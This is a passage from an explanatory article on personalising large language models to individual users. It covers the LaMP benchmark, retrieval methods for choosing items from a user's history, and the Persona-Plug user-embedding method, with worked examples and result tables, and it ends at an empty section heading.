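# Personalising large language models to individual users: methods, evaluation and the risk of sycophancy

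## What it means to personalise a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. By default, it treats everyone who types the same request alike. Personalisation makes its output depend on the user as well as the request. Search engines and recommender systems did this long before language models, as Salemi, Mysore and colleagues note in *LaMP* (2023). The large commercial assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now do it too, using a memory that carries information about the user from one conversation to the next, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026).

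Suppose two people who bought the same kettle each ask an assistant to write a review from the same notes: it boils a litre in under three minutes, the lid sticks, and it cost £35. The first buyer has posted sixty reviews, nearly all of them two or three blunt sentences that start with the fault. The second writes long, friendly reviews that describe the kitchen before the product. Both drafts should give the same price and boiling time and agree that the lid sticks, but they should differ in length, tone, which point comes first, and perhaps how much the sticking lid matters.

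*Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi et al., 2024), a survey of the field, sets out criteria for personalised output. The tone and style should match the user's, the content should suit the user's interests and situation, and the facts should be right, including those about the user. For example, an email for someone promoted from manager to director should carry the new title. A model may be right to predict two stars from one buyer and four from another for the same product, because a rating is the buyer's own verdict, but it would be wrong to mention an electrical fault to only one of them.

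### The task, stated formally

Salemi and colleagues gave the task the form that most later work uses. A user *u* makes a request *x*. The system also holds a user history, a set of earlier pairs H = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)}, where each yᵢ is something the user wrote, chose or approved in response to xᵢ. The model must produce a target output *y*. An ordinary model estimates P(y | x), the probability of an output given the request; a personalised one estimates P(y | x, H). (Salemi and colleagues call H the "user profile", a term that elsewhere usually means a short text stating facts or preferences of a user.)

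The formula does not specify what *y* is. If the buyer wants a draft review, the natural target is the review this buyer would have written, and anyone who has the real review can compare the draft with it. No such text exists when the same buyer asks which kettle to get, so the target is an answer that serves the buyer well. That answer may be nothing like the buyer's own prose, since someone who writes in curt fragments may still want a full explanation. Writing as the user would write and answering the user well are separate goals, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

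Zhang and colleagues treat the acceptable outputs for one user as a subset of the outputs that are good for the request in general, and note that two users' subsets may not overlap at all. On this view, personalisation only chooses among good answers. But their formal definition of "good" is weaker than this suggests, because it only requires the model to assign the output a probability above some threshold, and a model can assign high probability to a falsehood.

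### What does not count

In role-play, a user asks the model to speak as somebody else, such as Socrates or a ship's doctor. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from personalisation, where the persona belongs to the user rather than the model. One system can do both. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Socrates character who tutors one particular person in philosophy and develops through their conversations.

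Adaptation to a demographic group uses a person's age, occupation or nationality instead of a record of what they did. Chen and colleagues observe that such personas draw on statistical stereotypes the model learned from its training text. If a model is told only that the kettle's buyer is a retired teacher of seventy, it can only write the review it associates with retired teachers. Zhang and colleagues count adaptation to groups as a coarser form of personalisation and recommend it where data on the individual is thin, but the stricter usage excludes it. The two are hard to separate in practice because user profiles often list age and job alongside the person's tastes.

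Personalisation differs from following an instruction in the current request. "Keep it under fifty words" produces a short review for anyone who types it, because the instruction is part of *x*. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes personalisation as the same task specification giving rise to different outcomes for different users. This suggests testing for personalisation by keeping the request fixed, changing the user, and seeing whether the output changes. By this test, following a typed instruction isn't personalisation, but saving it and applying it unasked to a later request is.

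### The machinery in brief

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including instructions and any other material. The model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). Tokens with similar uses have similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates every token's vector with a mix of other tokens' vectors, weighted by how well the vectors match, so the word "lid" in an old review can influence a sentence in a new one. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

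Training sets the numbers inside the layers, which are called the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training the model further on a narrower set of examples. In a frozen model, the weights stay fixed while training changes only something attached to the model, usually a small set of added weights called an adapter. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, a weight matrix W stays frozen and the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter holds 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many.

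### Four places where user information can enter

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2025) sorts the methods by whether they act on the model's input, the model itself or its training objective. Input can be text or vectors, and because these require quite different resources, it is better to treat them as separate categories, making four in total.

The simplest way to personalise a model is to put text about the user in the prompt. The system places some of the user's old reviews, or a summary of them, before the request. This requires no training, and the operator stores only the user's own text, but the model has to process the added tokens with every request. In LaMP's product-rating task, where the model predicts a rating from one to five, a user has about 185 past reviews on average. If these are as long as the reviews used as test inputs, a full history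 comes to 24,000 tokens or more. Current models can take in that much, but most systems shorten the prompt by retrieving only the few history items that best match the current request. A summary is shorter still, but loses detail.

Instead of describing the user in words, the system can compute a vector from the user's history, called a user embedding, and insert it among the token embeddings of the prompt. *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Persona-Plug, that does this with a frozen model. A single encoder of about 220 million weights serves all users, so no user needs a separately trained one. Each user's vector has 4,096 numbers and takes up eight kilobytes at two bytes per number. However, nobody can read the vector to check what it holds about a person, and the operator needs access to the model's internals, which a text-only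 interface to a commercial model does not give.

The third place to personalise a model is in its weights. Training an adapter on one person's history counts as personalisation, but training a model to do a task better for everybody does not, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Each user then needs a training run and a stored file, and the server must load the right file for each request. Salemi and Zamani's estimate for LaMP as a whole, repeated in the Persona-Plug paper by Liu and colleagues, is 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors and 18 terabytes of storage. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Salemi and colleagues set per-user fine-tuning aside in 2023 as too demanding for services with millions or billions of users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that operators can store adapters and switch between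 them across millions of users, and that training changes patterns of reasoning that prompts barely affect. It recommends combining prompts for the immediate context with training for stable preferences. Most people also leave little data, which cheap storage would not solve, so an adapter trained on a dozen reviews may learn chance features of those reviews.

The last part that can be personalised is the training objective, the quantity that training tries to raise or lower. Developers commonly train assistants on judgements pooled from many people: a reward model learns to predict which of two answers the raters prefer, and the assistant learns to score well with it. If half the raters like formal answers and half like casual ones, the pooled reward doesn't record who liked which. Personalised alignment uses a separate reward for each user or each kind of preference. This requires people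 to say repeatedly which answer they prefer, and few users will. Some methods avoid this by training several models, one for each of a few preset preferences, and blending them in proportions that suit the user, so they need to store only a handful of numbers per user. In their survey, Liu and colleagues are sceptical of how well this works for real users, because there are often only about three preset preferences, and real users come with a history of interactions and no stated proportions.

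One system can combine these methods. The objective is a slightly different kind of method from the others, because what a model learns from it is usually stored in some set of weights. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no technique is best in general; the choice depends on the available data, the computing budget and how much personalisation is needed.

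### Scoring a text against what the user wrote

When the goal is to write as the user would, researchers compare the output with what the user actually wrote, called the reference text. The standard score is ROUGE, which Lin introduced in 2004 for grading machine-written summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L counts the words in their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Dividing either count by the length of the reference gives recall (R), and dividing it by the length of the generated text gives precision (P). The F-measure combines them as 2PR / (P + R). Lin defined ROUGE-1 as recall alone, but current software commonly reports the F-measure for both scores.

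Suppose the user wrote "the kettle boils fast but leaks" (six words), and the model produced "the kettle leaks but it boils fast" (seven words). All six of the user's words appear in the output, so recall is 6/6, precision is 6/7 and ROUGE-1 is 0.92. The longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences is "the kettle boils fast" (four words), so recall is 4/6, precision is 4/7 and ROUGE-L is 0.62. ROUGE-L is lower because the two sentences order their shared words differently.

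Neither score measures meaning. On both, "The kettle boils fast but never leaks" gets 0.92 even though it reverses the user's complaint, while "Water heats quickly though the seal drips" gets 0.15 even though it agrees with the user on every point.

The main alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. Tseng and colleagues cite evidence that its judgements can agree with human ones more closely than traditional metrics do. However, an LLM judge can assess personalisation only if it has some account of the user.

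### LaMP

LaMP (Language Model Personalization) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with agreed scoring. Salemi and colleagues released it in April 2023. It has seven tasks; the model produces a label in three of them and a short text in the other four.

| Task | Input | Target | User history | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1, citation identification | A paper by the user and two candidate references | The one the user cited | The user's other papers | Accuracy |
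| LaMP-2, movie tagging | A film description | One of 15 tags | Films the user tagged | Accuracy, F1 |
| LaMP-3, product rating | The text of a review | One to five stars | Past reviews with ratings | MAE, RMSE |
| LaMP-4, news headlines | An article | Its headline | The journalist's other articles | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
| LaMP-5, scholarly titles | An abstract | The paper's title | The author's other papers | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
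| LaMP-6, email subjects | An email | Its subject line | The sender's other emails | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
| LaMP-7, tweet paraphrasing | A reworded tweet | The original tweet | The user's other tweets | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |

Accuracy is the share of correct labels, and F1 is the F-measure applied to labels. MAE is the average error in stars. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more. Lower MAE and RMSE are better.

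Some of the tasks have quirks that affect how their results should be read. LaMP-2 was at first a news categorisation task, and later work such as *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) uses both that version (LaMP-2N) and the newer one (LaMP-2M). The emails in LaMP-6 come from a restricted collection, so many researchers leave that task out. The input in LaMP-7 is a real tweet reworded by GPT-3.5, and the model under test has to recover the user's own wording.

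LaMP divides its data in two ways. The user-based split puts different people in the training and test sets to measure how well a method works for new users. The time-based split sorts each person's items by date. The oldest items become the user history, and later ones supply the training, validation and test questions, in that order. For headlines, these three sets take 20, 10 and 10 per cent of a journalist's articles. The time-based split is closer to how an assistant handles a new request from an existing user, and it keeps the user's later writing out of the history.

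Scores on the writing tasks are low. In the original experiments, a small fine-tuned model scored a ROUGE-1 of 0.159 on headlines in the time-based split without user history, and 0.177 with it. Even the personalised headlines shared only about a sixth of their words with the journalist's. This is not very surprising, because an article can have many good headlines and ROUGE-1 is calculated here against only the one the journalist wrote.

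Salemi and colleagues acknowledge several limits of LaMP. They kept to short texts because long ones are hard to evaluate, a gap that the later benchmark LongLaMP aimed to fill. Much of the data was public, so models may have been trained on it. Scores like ROUGE also leave the user out of the evaluation. In all seven tasks, the output is compared with something the user had already written or chosen, so a method can score well without anyone asking whether a user would like its answers.

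## Relevance: choosing which parts of a user's history the model reads

The average user history in LaMP ranges from about 16 items for tweets to about 205 for news articles, yet in most retrieval experiments the model reads only four or five of them. A component called the retriever selects these items, and most retrievers pick those that most resemble the current request. Resemblance is easy to compute, but an old review of the same product as the new one can still reveal little about how its author usually writes.

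### From request to prompt

*Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani, 2024) describes the usual pipeline. The system first builds a query by dropping the standing instructions from the request. If the request is to write a headline for an article, the query is the article. The retriever then scores every item in the user's history against the query, and the system keeps the *k* highest-scoring items, with *k* set to four in the paper's experiments.

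Finally, a template turns the selected items into text. For headlines, each item becomes a line stating that the old headline is the title for the old article. The system joins the four lines with "and" and puts the new article after them. The model therefore reads four examples of how this journalist titles an article before writing the new headline.

The model was FlanT5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, and its input was capped at 512 tokens. Its weights were kept frozen, partly to protect privacy, since a model fine-tuned on personal text can memorise that text.

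### Three ways to score an item

BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, counts shared words. The score of an item *d* for a query is the sum, over the query's words *t*, of

IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b|d|/L)),

where f is the number of times *t* occurs in the item, |d| is the item's length, L is the average length, and k₁ and b are constants, often 1.5 and 0.75. IDF(t) is commonly ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of items and n the number that contain *t*. Rare words therefore count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long items gain nothing just by containing more words. BM25 has no access to meaning, so "lid" and "cover" are simply different words.

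Contriever is a neural network that compares meanings by converting the query into one vector and each item in the user's history into another. An item's score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is found by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. Contriever was trained without human relevance labels, by learning to give similar vectors to passages cut from the same document. The simplest method, recency, ignores the query and selects the latest items.

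Suppose a buyer with five past reviews wants a new one written, and the query is "kettle boils fast, lid sticks".

| Date | Product | Past review | BM25 score | Recency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Kettle | Kettle boils fast, handle gets hot | 4.16 | 5 |
| June 2023 | Slow cooker | Lid sticks and the seal leaks | 2.77 | 4 |
| January 2024 | Travel urn | Heats water quickly but cover jams | 0 | 3 |
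| May 2025 | Running shoes | Sole split open after one month | 0 | 2 |
| November 2025 | Novel | Far too long and badly edited | 0 | 1 |

Each query word occurs once, in one review out of five, so its IDF is ln 4, or 1.39. The reviews are all six words long, so the rest of the formula equals 1. The old kettle review shares three words with the query and the slow cooker review shares two. With *k* set to two, BM25 would give the model those two reviews, while recency would give it the reviews of the novel and the shoes. The travel urn review scores zero under BM25, although it describes almost the same experience as the new review. Contriever would probably rank it high. But if the buyer's style had changed in the past year, only recency would reliably select reviews that show the change.

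Speed was once a reason to prefer BM25 to neural retrievers such as Contriever. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) reports that neural retrievers added 10 to 30 seconds per request, far too long for a voice assistant. The delay depends heavily on the set-up. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 365 milliseconds for a complete answer with Contriever and 360 with BM25 in *Less Is Personal*.

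### Training a retriever on the model's output

Search engines can learn from the results people click on. Personalised writing has no equivalent, because nobody, probably not even the user, knows which old item would help the model most. Salemi and colleagues use the quality of the model's output instead. They start with Contriever and take its 16 highest-ranked items for each training request. They give the model one item at a time and score each output against the user's real text or label, using ROUGE-1 for the writing tasks. Eval(d) is the model's score with item *d* in the prompt.

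Their method ROPG-RL uses these scores for reinforcement learning. It turns the retriever's scores into probabilities,

π(d | x) = exp(score(x, d)) / Σ exp(score(x, d′)),

draws an item from them, and computes a reward, Eval(d) − Eval(d₀), where d₀ is the item that the untrained Contriever would have put first. If an old review leads to a ROUGE-1 of 0.30 and Contriever's choice leads to 0.22, the reward is 0.08, and training makes that review more probable. Items with a negative reward become less probable.

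ROPG-KD uses knowledge distillation, which trains one system to reproduce the outputs of another. It computes a target probability for each item, exp(Eval(d)) / Σ exp(Eval(d′)), and trains the retriever to approximate these probabilities. The retriever therefore learns from the comparison between all 16 items, even when none of them scores higher than Contriever's top-ranked item. However, the target is rather flat, because Eval runs from 0 to 1 and a perfect item can be at most 2.7 times as probable as a useless one. If only one of the 16 items produces the right label, its target probability is 0.15, and each of the others has 0.06.

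An item in the user's history is relevant if it makes the model's output more like what the user wrote or chose. This definition suits ghost-writing. Requests for advice have no reference text to compare the output with, so training on them requires another measure of a good answer.

Salemi and colleagues also found that no retriever was best for every request. They compared six options: BM25, recency, Contriever, the two ROPG retrievers and no history at all. Using no history accounted for between 8.5 and 18.4 per cent of the wins, depending on the task, and recency for 15.2 to 18.1 per cent. An even split would be 16.7 per cent. They then built RSPG, a model that picks one of the six options for each request. RSPG-Pre reads the six candidate prompts and picks one before the language model writes anything. RSPG-Post has the language model answer all six prompts and reads the answers too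 before picking, which requires six generations for every request.

### What retrieval adds on LaMP

In the Persona-Plug paper, Liu and colleagues compare these methods on LaMP's test sets, using the time-based split. All the methods use a frozen FlanT5-XXL, and those that use retrieval select four items.

| Task and metric | No history | Recency | BM25 | Contriever | ROPG-RL | ROPG-KD | RSPG-Pre | RSPG-Post |
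|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1, accuracy | 0.502 | 0.622 | 0.626 | 0.636 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.663 | 0.672 |
| LaMP-2, accuracy | 0.359 | 0.377 | 0.387 | 0.396 | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.405 | 0.430 |
| LaMP-3, MAE (lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.296 | 0.298 | 0.299 | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.282 | 0.264 |
| LaMP-4, ROUGE-1 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.187 | 0.190 | 0.203 |
| LaMP-5, ROUGE-1 | 0.478 | 0.475 | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.475 | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.480 |
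| LaMP-7, ROUGE-1 | 0.449 | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 0.448 | 0.441 | 0.450 | 0.461 |

The clearest gain is on LaMP-1, where the model must say which of two papers a researcher cited. Without the researcher's history, its accuracy is 0.502, about the same as guessing. Accuracy rises to between 0.622 and 0.636 with the untrained retrievers, and to 0.672 with RSPG-Post. This makes sense because a researcher's other papers are direct evidence of what they cite.

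The writing tasks gain much less. Headlines improve by 0.027 at best and scholarly titles by 0.005. On tweets, all three untrained retrievers do slightly worse than using no history, probably because the reworded tweet already contains the content and old tweets about other things mostly distract the model. Email subjects are the exception. Salemi and colleagues, who had access to that restricted collection, saw ROUGE-1 rise from 0.335 to between 0.401 and 0.412 with untrained retrieval, and to 0.433 with RSPG-Post.

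They also calculated the score of a perfect selector, one that always picks the best of the six options. On LaMP-1 it would reach 0.798, well above RSPG-Post, so better selection could still help a good deal there. On tweets it would reach only 0.470, so with this model and these prompts, old tweets can help only a little, however well the system chooses among the six options.

The trained retrievers are less clearly useful with other models. Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, tested several of these methods on LaMP's validation sets with Qwen2.5-7B, a newer open model. ROPG did no better than ordinary dense retrieval on any of the six tasks, and its error on product ratings was clearly higher (0.483 against 0.414). With this model, BM25 did improve the score on tweets slightly, from 0.448 to 0.464. Both results suggest that an item's usefulness depends on the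 model that reads it, which is a drawback for a retriever trained on one model's output.

### Summaries instead of items, or alongside them

A written summary covers the whole history in a few sentences. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* describes a method in which a language model writes the summary in advance and the system stores it, so the user doesn't wait. The summary then goes into the prompt alone or with a retrieved item. The small model that did the final task had limited space for input, so the researchers had to cut the retrieved items from four to one or none to fit the summary in.

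In Wang and colleagues' experiments, summaries by a 14-billion-parameter model beat dense retrieval on product ratings, with an error of 0.355 against 0.414, and narrowly on scholarly titles. They lost on the other four tasks, most clearly on citations, at 0.488 against 0.529. A possible reason is that "rarely gives five stars" helps predict any rating, whereas a sentence about research interests may omit the one paper that would identify the reference the researcher cited. But *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026) states a different pattern in its title. For a frozen agent, the personas matched retrieval at choosing labels but did worse at predicting numbers. Probably neither pattern is general, because so much depends on what the summary mentions.

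Some researchers train the model that summarises a user's history. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe Matryoshka, which fine-tunes this model and leaves the answering model unchanged. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) presents BUMP, which learns to generate user profiles by self-supervision, meaning that its training signal comes from the data themselves.

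### Ranking by the user as well as the request

A summary can also help to choose the items. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User-Aware Recall*, do this in PPRO, a system for assistants that answer questions about months of earlier conversation. A language model breaks the conversations into single facts, called episodic memories. It groups similar facts and summarises each group, then condenses the summaries into a user profile of three to five sentences. Each fact *e* gets the score

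0.8 × cos(query, e) + 0.2 × cos(profile, e) + bonus,

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, a measure of how closely their directions agree. The bonus is 0.05 for each match between query and fact in tense, in certainty, and in whether the statement is factual or subjective.

Suppose one fact has a similarity of 0.70 to the query and 0.30 to the profile, and another has similarities of 0.66 and 0.60. The first ranks higher on the query alone, but the second ranks higher on the combined score, by 0.65 to 0.62 before any bonus. Three matches add a bonus of 0.15, which is enough to outweigh a gap of almost 0.19 in similarity to the query.

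PPRO also rewrites the query. During training, the rewriter produces eight versions of each query, and the system rewards those that retrieve the right evidence and lead to a correct answer.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about ten long conversations, PPRO scored a word-overlap F1 of 48.2 with GPT-4o and an untrained rewriter, compared with 40.9 for the best earlier system, SimpleMem. On LongMemEval-S, which uses longer histories, an LLM judge marked 81.5 per cent of PPRO's answers correct and 75.9 per cent of SimpleMem's.

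The profile accounts for a modest part of this. In a version with Qwen2.5-7B and the trained rewriter, removing the profile lowered F1 from 43.2 to 40.8. Jiang and colleagues removed it from the final prompt as well as from the ranking, so its use in ranking contributed at most 2.4 points. When they tested the ranking separately, the profile made little difference to short lists of retrieved facts and helped more with long ones.

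A profile can also mislead the system. One speaker, James, had said that he wanted to learn something new, but the profile favoured memories about self-improvement, so the system answered that he wanted to improve himself. This was plausible but wasn't what he had said. With the trained rewriter, the system found the reason he gave. These benchmarks test whether an assistant remembers a person correctly, not whether it can imitate that person's writing.

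### Choosing how much to read

Liu and colleagues, in *Less Is Personal*, question retrieving a fixed number of items, *k*, for every request. They tested several history lengths with Qwen3.5-9B and Contriever, and combined the results on six LaMP tasks into one quality index. The index was 96.2 with no history, peaked at 98.7 with five items and fell to 97.9 with ten. Adding history made the output worse for 13 per cent of requests with one item, 23 per cent with five and 32 per cent with ten.

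Their method, ENOUGH, looks for what they call a minimal sufficient profile: the cheapest selection of items that does nearly as well as the best available one. Contriever supplies 20 candidates. A small network then adds one item at a time, up to ten, or stops, possibly before adding any. To train it, the researchers tried out many sequences of items and gave each the value

gain + 0.4 × specificity − 0.1 × cost.

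Gain is the increase in the probability that the frozen model assigns to the user's real text, compared with having no history. Cost is the number of tokens added. Specificity is how much more the user's own item helps than similar items by other people used in its place, which tests whether the item is personal at all.

ENOUGH came first on all six tasks, usually by a small margin. It scored 68.6 per cent on citations, against 67.1 for the best rival and 64.5 for plain Contriever, and its ROUGE-1 on headlines was 0.199, against 0.194 for the best rival. It had a larger advantage in the amount of history it used, averaging 510 tokens per request against 905 for PURPLE, the strongest rival overall. PURPLE, which comes from *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026), learns which items to choose and in what order, but always returns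 a fixed number. In an audit, ENOUGH stopped too early in 8.8 per cent of cases and too late in 10.7 per cent.

### Habits and groups

PHF, a framework by Wang and colleagues, does not equate relevance with similarity to the request. It borrows three terms from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A practice is a single act, such as writing one review. Repeated practices form a habitus, a lasting disposition, and people with a similar habitus share a field.

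An encoder turns each item in the user's history into a vector. The system replaces that vector with the sum of three standard vectors from small fixed sets, which removes some incidental detail. A weighted average of these sums represents the habitus. A clustering algorithm sorts users into ten groups, and the centre of the user's group represents the field. The system places both vectors before the request and does not change the language model's weights.

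With Qwen2.5-7B, PHF scored 0.631 on citations, compared with 0.529 for dense retrieval. It also lowered the rating error from 0.414 to 0.260 and raised the scores for headlines from 0.171 to 0.193 and for tweets from 0.462 to 0.535. Part of this advantage may arise because PHF was trained on these tasks, unlike plain dense retrieval.

Without the habitus, accuracy on citations fell to 0.501, about chance. The case for the field is weaker for writing, where removing it raised the headline score slightly, to 0.199. The habitus is less long-term than its name implies. The weight of item number *t*, counting from the oldest, is proportional to exp(√t). Wang and colleagues chose the square root so that recent items would not dominate, but in a history of 185 items the newest 19 receive about half the total weight. A plain average did better on movie tags, headlines and titles but much worse on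 citations.

### When the closest item is untypical

For example, a reviewer might nearly always write two blunt sentences, but her only kettle review might be four warm paragraphs because her cousin designed the kettle. When she asks for a review of a new kettle, BM25 and Contriever will both rank that review first. If *k* is one, the draft will imitate her least typical review. If *k* is four, the other three may bring the draft closer to her usual style.

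Training the retriever with ROPG would not solve this, because the retriever scores each item against the request without using the rest of the history. It could learn that gushing reviews generally make poor examples, but not that this one is unusual for her. PPRO's profile might mention that she is blunt, but the similarity between that sentence and a review probably depends more on topic than on tone. ENOUGH's controller uses both the items already selected and the remaining candidates, so it could in principle skip the unusual review, but its 20 candidates all come from Contriever. PHF would dilute that review among the others, unless the review was recent.

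Choosing typical items instead doesn't solve the problem either. Another reviewer might be curt about everything except kitchen equipment, which he describes carefully because he cooks for a living. For him, the long kettle review is the right example to imitate. If each history contains only one kettle review, no retriever can distinguish the two cases, and a second kettle review would help more than a better formula. In their survey, Liu and colleagues say the key challenge of personalised retrieval is selecting data that are representative as well as relevant.

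*Less Is Personal* suggests that only part of retrieval's benefit comes from the items being the user's own. Items selected from the user's history raised the log-probability of the real text by 0.041 per token, compared with 0.024 for other people's items matched on topic and length, and 0.012 for random items by other people. A relevant example evidently helps the model whoever wrote it, so a rise in ROUGE after retrieval doesn't establish that the model has picked up anything about the user.

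### Does selection lose the user's style?

In the Persona-Plug paper, Liu and colleagues argue that a model needs a user's overall style more than particular old texts, and that picking the few items closest to the request breaks up the history that shows this style. When they restricted their own method to four items per user, its scores fell on nearly every measure.

Retrieval can help even when the model already has an embedding of the user's whole history. Adding one retrieved item to Persona-Plug's user embedding improved results on five of the six validation sets. Scores rose from 0.487 to 0.498 for scholarly titles and from 0.534 to 0.547 for tweets. Only movie tagging got worse, falling from 0.565 to 0.545. The embedding evidently loses details, such as exact phrases, that a single old text can supply.

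Retrieval need not be limited to four items, a limit that suited a model with a 512-token input, because current models can read far more. But in the *Less Is Personal* tests, quality fell when the number of items rose from five to ten. All ten were the items closest to the request, so the result is evidence against adding more similar items. It doesn't show whether combining a few similar items with a few typical ones would do better, and a retriever could supply that mixture without any change to the language model.

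## The user embedding: how Persona-Plug works and what it achieved

Persona-Plug turns every item in a user's history into a vector, takes a weighted average of the vectors, and places the result before the request as if it were one extra word. Liu and colleagues, who released the method in 2024 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in 2025, argue that such a vector captures a person's general habits better than a few retrieved texts can. Persona-Plug outperformed every method they compared it with on LaMP's test sets. It is less certain how much of that success comes from the user's history, because Persona-Plug also learned each task from thousands of examples, while the language model in the retrieval systems had no such training.

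### From a history to one vector

The system uses two copies of BGE-base, a small network that turns a text of up to 512 tokens into a vector of 768 numbers. One copy, the history encoder, processes the old items, and the other, the input encoder, processes the current request. Training changes the input encoder and leaves the history encoder frozen. BGE-base has about 110 million weights, so the 220 million that Liu and colleagues report for the encoder presumably covers both copies.

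Freezing the history encoder saves a lot of computation, because the operator can compute the vector of each old review once and store it. If the encoder changed during training, every step would have to re-encode whole histories, which average 185 items in the product-rating task.

Call the vector of the request **x** and the vector of old item *i* **h**ᵢ. Their dot product measures how well the item matches the request. A function called softmax turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1:

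wᵢ = exp(**x** · **h**ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(**x** · **h**ₖ).

The language model needs longer vectors than BGE-base produces (4,096 numbers for FlanT5-XXL), so a small two-layer network, the projector, converts each one. The user embedding **P** is the weighted sum of the converted vectors:

**P** = Σᵢ wᵢ Proj(**h**ᵢ).

Suppose a buyer has reviewed a kettle, a slow cooker and a novel, and now wants a review of a new kettle. The dot products of the three past reviews with the request are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the projector produces only two numbers per review: (0.9, 0.2) for the kettle, (0.8, 0.4) for the slow cooker and (0.1, 0.9) for the novel.

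| Dot products | Weights | User embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.80, 0.31) |
| 20, 10, 0 | almost 1, almost 0, almost 0 | (0.90, 0.20) |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.60, 0.50) |

When the old kettle review's dot product is much larger than the others, that review gets nearly all the weight, and the method behaves much like retrieving one item, except that the model receives a vector instead of the review's words. When the dot products are all equal, the result is a plain average of the whole history, whatever the request.

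If the buyer next asks for a review of a novel, the weights change and so does the embedding. *Personality Latents* (2026) contrasts this with methods that learn one fixed vector per person. The name "user embedding" is slightly misleading, since the vector represents a user and a request together.

### Training through a frozen model

The language model receives the sequence

[**I**; **P**; request; words written so far].

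**I** is the instruction embedding, a trained vector that is the same for every user and helps the model with the task in general. The training objective is to make the user's real text as probable as possible, one token at a time:

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | **I**, **P**, *x*, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all users and all tokens. If the buyer's real review continues with "leaks" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.2, the word adds 1.61 to the loss. If a better user embedding raises the probability to 0.4, it adds only 0.92.

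Training works backwards through the frozen model's layers to find how each number in **P** should change to lower the loss, then adjusts only the projector, the input encoder and **I**. The retriever in ROPG gets much less information from training because it learns only from the score of a finished output. Liu and colleagues trained Persona-Plug separately for each task, using just two passes through the data, or one for product ratings.

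As with ROPG, the target is always something the user wrote or chose, so the method learns to imitate the user, not to give good advice.

### Scores on LaMP

The table gives results on the test sets of LaMP's time-based split. All the methods start from FlanT5-XXL. Liu and colleagues copied the scores for per-user adapters from *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning...* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) because repeating the experiment would have taken too many resources.

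| Task and metric | No history | Per-user adapters | Best retrieval method | Persona-Plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1, accuracy | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.700 |
| LaMP-2, accuracy | 0.359 | 0.360 | 0.430 | 0.559 |
| LaMP-2, F1 | 0.276 | 0.278 | 0.339 | 0.495 |
| LaMP-3, MAE (lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| LaMP-4, ROUGE-1 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| LaMP-5, ROUGE-1 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.487 |
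| LaMP-7, ROUGE-1 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.537 |

RSPG-Post is the best retrieval method on every task except scholarly titles (LaMP-5), where Contriever and RSPG-Pre tie for first. Persona-Plug's advantage is large on movie tags and tweets, moderate on citations and ratings, and small on headlines and titles. The 0.004 difference on titles could easily be chance, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars.

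In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues suggested that the two large gains arose because tagging films and rewording tweets depend more on a person's general taste or way of writing than on the content of any one old item. This is plausible for tweets, but the evidence on movie tags points largely to a different explanation related to training.

### The claimed range of improvement

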